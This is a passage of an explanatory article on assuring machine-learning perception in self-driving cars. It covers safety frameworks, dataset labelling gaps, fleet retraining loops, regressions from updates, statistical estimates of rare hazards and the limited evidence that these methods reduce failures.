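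The frameworks are also limited in scope. Paterson and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for conventional supervised learning and left out generative models such as large language models. Developers of driving networks built on such models would have to adapt it. In their paper on hands-off driving, Abbaspour and colleagues explain that ISO/PAS 8800 applies when a safety-critical component contains an AI model. If an earlier analysis graded a perception module as not safety-critical, the team may never apply the standard to it.

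The main risk for a reviewer is treating documentation as proof that the data are good. In their survey of datasets, Abbaspour and colleagues list correctness among the properties that KITTI explicitly addresses. Yet when other researchers had KITTI's training images annotated again, the number of labelled objects rose by 60 percent. Both findings can be true, because a dataset's makers can describe how they ensured correct labels and still leave many objects unlabelled. A reviewer can find these omissions only by re-examining a sample of the images.

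### Learning from the fleet

Self-driving car companies supplement these analyses with the data flywheel, a loop in which they collect failures from cars in service, label them, retrain the model and send it back to the fleet.

Much of this work is now automatic. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a learned "critic" at Waymo that flags poor driving in the company's recordings. Waymo then feeds those cases into a simulator, where the driving software can train on them. Labelling models that run in a data centre can be larger than the model in the car and can use later frames. If a wheelchair user is unrecognisable at 40 metres but clear at 10, the labelling model can track her backwards through the recording and label the frames in which the car failed to detect her.

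The loop works best on frequent failures that leave a trace. A driver's intervention, a sudden stop or a disagreement between camera and lidar can trigger a recording, but the car records nothing when it simply fails to detect a wheelchair user on the pavement. If the large labelling model also fails to recognise her, it will label her as background, and retraining will strengthen the fault.

Even a good feedback loop detects a fault only after people have been exposed to it. The hypothetical fleet of 2,000 vehicles encounters a wheelchair user in the triggering conditions 73 times a year. If the detector fails in 40 percent of these encounters, it fails about 29 times a year. Suppose the company flags one failure in ten and needs 50 examples for retraining. Collecting them from failures alone would take about 17 years. At one injury about every seven years, two or three people would be hurt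 in that time.

After one flagged failure involving a wheelchair user at night, a sensible company would not wait for more. It could search its recordings for similar cases, including those the detector handled correctly, or pay people to be filmed on a closed road. Flagged failures would then serve mainly to show what data to collect. This is much faster than waiting, but somebody has to look at a single odd recording and work out what kind of case it belongs to.

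Retraining the detector also cannot make up for a camera that records too little light or a planner that ranks its priorities wrongly. Companies use simulators and generative "world models" (networks that produce artificial driving scenes) to supply cases the fleet has not met. These can produce many variations of a case that developers have thought of, but a world model trained on the fleet's recordings may have the same gaps as the recordings.

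### What a repair can break

Retraining a network can change all its parameters, and so its outputs on inputs unrelated to the repair, whereas a programmer can often change one function in conventional software and leave the rest alone. Carter and colleagues quote a principle Google engineers formulated in 2015, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and therefore want the team to re-examine the safety requirements and test cases whenever the dataset changes.

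An updated model can have a better total score and still fail on images that the old model handled correctly. Suppose the old model fails on 200 of 10,000 test images and the new one on 150. The new model may have corrected 50 failures and caused none, or corrected 120 and caused 70. Engineers can tell which happened only by comparing the two models image by image. If the 70 new failures include most of the test images of children, the team should reject the update despite its better score.

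Retraining a model to repair one weakness can make it better or worse elsewhere. Among the 50 ImageNet networks, a different random seed alone could change accuracy on unusual images, so a retrained model may acquire a weakness by chance. In tests of HiBug2, repairing one weak slice also improved related ones.

Waymo's school-bus fault and Cruise's articulated-bus fault both began with a software release, which shows that updates can introduce faults in road vehicles. Neither company has disclosed whether the change involved retraining, so these are not proven cases of a data repair that caused another fault.

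To test a repair, a team also needs data that it did not use to make the repair. If it trains on all 50 of its examples of wheelchair users at night, it has none left for testing. If it holds back 25 and the new model detects every one, the miss rate could still be about 11 percent. A company under pressure to release an update within days will rarely have the 300 fresh encounters it needs, and may do better to restrict the cars until it has them.

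### Whether the rare cases run out

Developers disagree about how far this loop can reduce the problem. Some expect scale to make it negligible. Abbaspour and colleagues report that Tesla is aiming for 10 billion miles of supervised driving data as a threshold for safe driving without supervision. Others expect rare cases to keep appearing and would restrict what the system may do, much as researchers at the German Aerospace Center propose for drones.

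A simple calculation shows the source of the disagreement. It compares two hypothetical cases in which a fleet meets a dangerous surprise once every 1,000 hours. The first has 100 kinds of surprise, and the second has 100,000 kinds, each a thousand times rarer. The calculation assumes that the company repairs each kind perfectly after meeting it once. If a kind occurs r times per hour, the share of its risk that remains after t hours is e^(−rt).

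| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind occurs once in | 100,000 hours | 100 million hours |
| Kinds met after 1 million hours | All 100 | About 1,000 |
| Surprises still to come | One in 22 million hours | One in 1,010 hours |

The 2,000-vehicle fleet drives a million hours in 50 days. By then, repairs have almost eliminated the problem if there are 100 kinds, but in the other case a thousand perfect repairs have made the fleet only about 1 percent safer.

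The case for scale depends largely on how far a model generalises from each repair. Suppose the 100,000 kinds form 1,000 families of 100, and repairing one member repairs the whole family. After 5 million hours, the rate of surprises would have fallen by more than 99 percent, compared with 5 percent if every kind needed its own repair. The evidence on generalisation is mixed, as tests of very large networks on objects in unusual poses showed. New scooters, road layouts and cameras also add kinds that no past data could contain.

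A company could use the Good–Turing estimate, a standard result in statistics, to judge which case applies to it. The chance that the next surprise is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of surprises. After a million hours, this is almost zero in the case with 100 kinds and 99 percent in the other. The result depends on how engineers sort surprises into kinds, but even a rough figure would be more informative than total mileage. The chance of missing a rare trigger falls gradually as mileage grows, with no sudden drop at 10 billion miles. A trigger that occurs on average once in that distance has a 41 percent chance of being absent from 9 billion miles of data and a 37 percent chance for 10 billion.

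Restriction also makes a car less useful. If it stays off unlit roads, people may drive themselves there instead, with their own risk of a crash. Restriction cannot exclude some triggers, such as wheelchair users crossing at night, because they occur on ordinary streets everywhere. And a company can exclude a condition only if it suspects that the condition is a problem. A small domain still helps against unknown faults, because it contains fewer kinds of surprise and each vehicle hour covers more of them. It is therefore better to start with a small domain and expand it when new kinds of surprise have become rare. A company may also have to shrink the domain, as Waymo did in November 2026 when it withdrew from motorways after its cars had again entered closed lanes.

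### Evidence that failures fall

The best evidence that these methods reduce failures comes from benchmark tests of single techniques, such as training a model to improve on its worst-performing group in Waterbirds, or the monitor that learned from a detector's mistakes. The gains were large, but the researchers knew in advance which failures to measure.

Hazard analysis of datasets lacks comparable evidence. Carter and colleagues explain their method but do not try it on a model. Qi and colleagues found plausible causes and remedies for their underwater vehicle, but did not check whether the remedies reduced its errors or how many hazards the experts had overlooked. In Abbaspour and colleagues' worked case, a validation tool should reject a set of 11,000 images because only 9,500 are annotated. This is a useful check for missing annotations, but it does not show whether a model trained on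 an accepted set would be safer.

The evidence for the frameworks is similarly limited. Cima and colleagues report that developers have successfully tried the W-shaped process in other aviation applications, which suggests that it is feasible. Showing that it prevents failures would require comparing similar systems developed with and without it, and no such comparison seems to exist for any of the four frameworks. Such comparisons are often missing in safety engineering because accidents are rare and no company builds the same product twice for an experiment. But older software standards are backed by decades of aircraft service, and learned components do not yet have such a record.

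Outsiders can't easily judge whether retraining works, because companies rarely publish failure rates for a particular fault before and after a repair. Cruise reported no further collisions of the same kind when it recalled the software behind the bus crash, but only weeks had passed since the crash. Waymo updated its cars after the school-bus and construction-zone recalls, and both kinds of event continued. Without the distance driven before and after each update, outsiders can't tell whether the events became rarer per mile.

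Researchers could test the analytical methods cheaply by removing 20 conditions from a dataset with good coverage and asking several teams to find what was missing, some with a method such as CV-HAZOP and some without. If a team found 14 of the 20, its true success rate would probably lie between 46 and 88 percent, so the experiment would need more missing conditions or more teams to tell two good methods apart. The researchers would also tend to remove conditions they had already thought of, so the experiment would probably overstate how well the methods find others.
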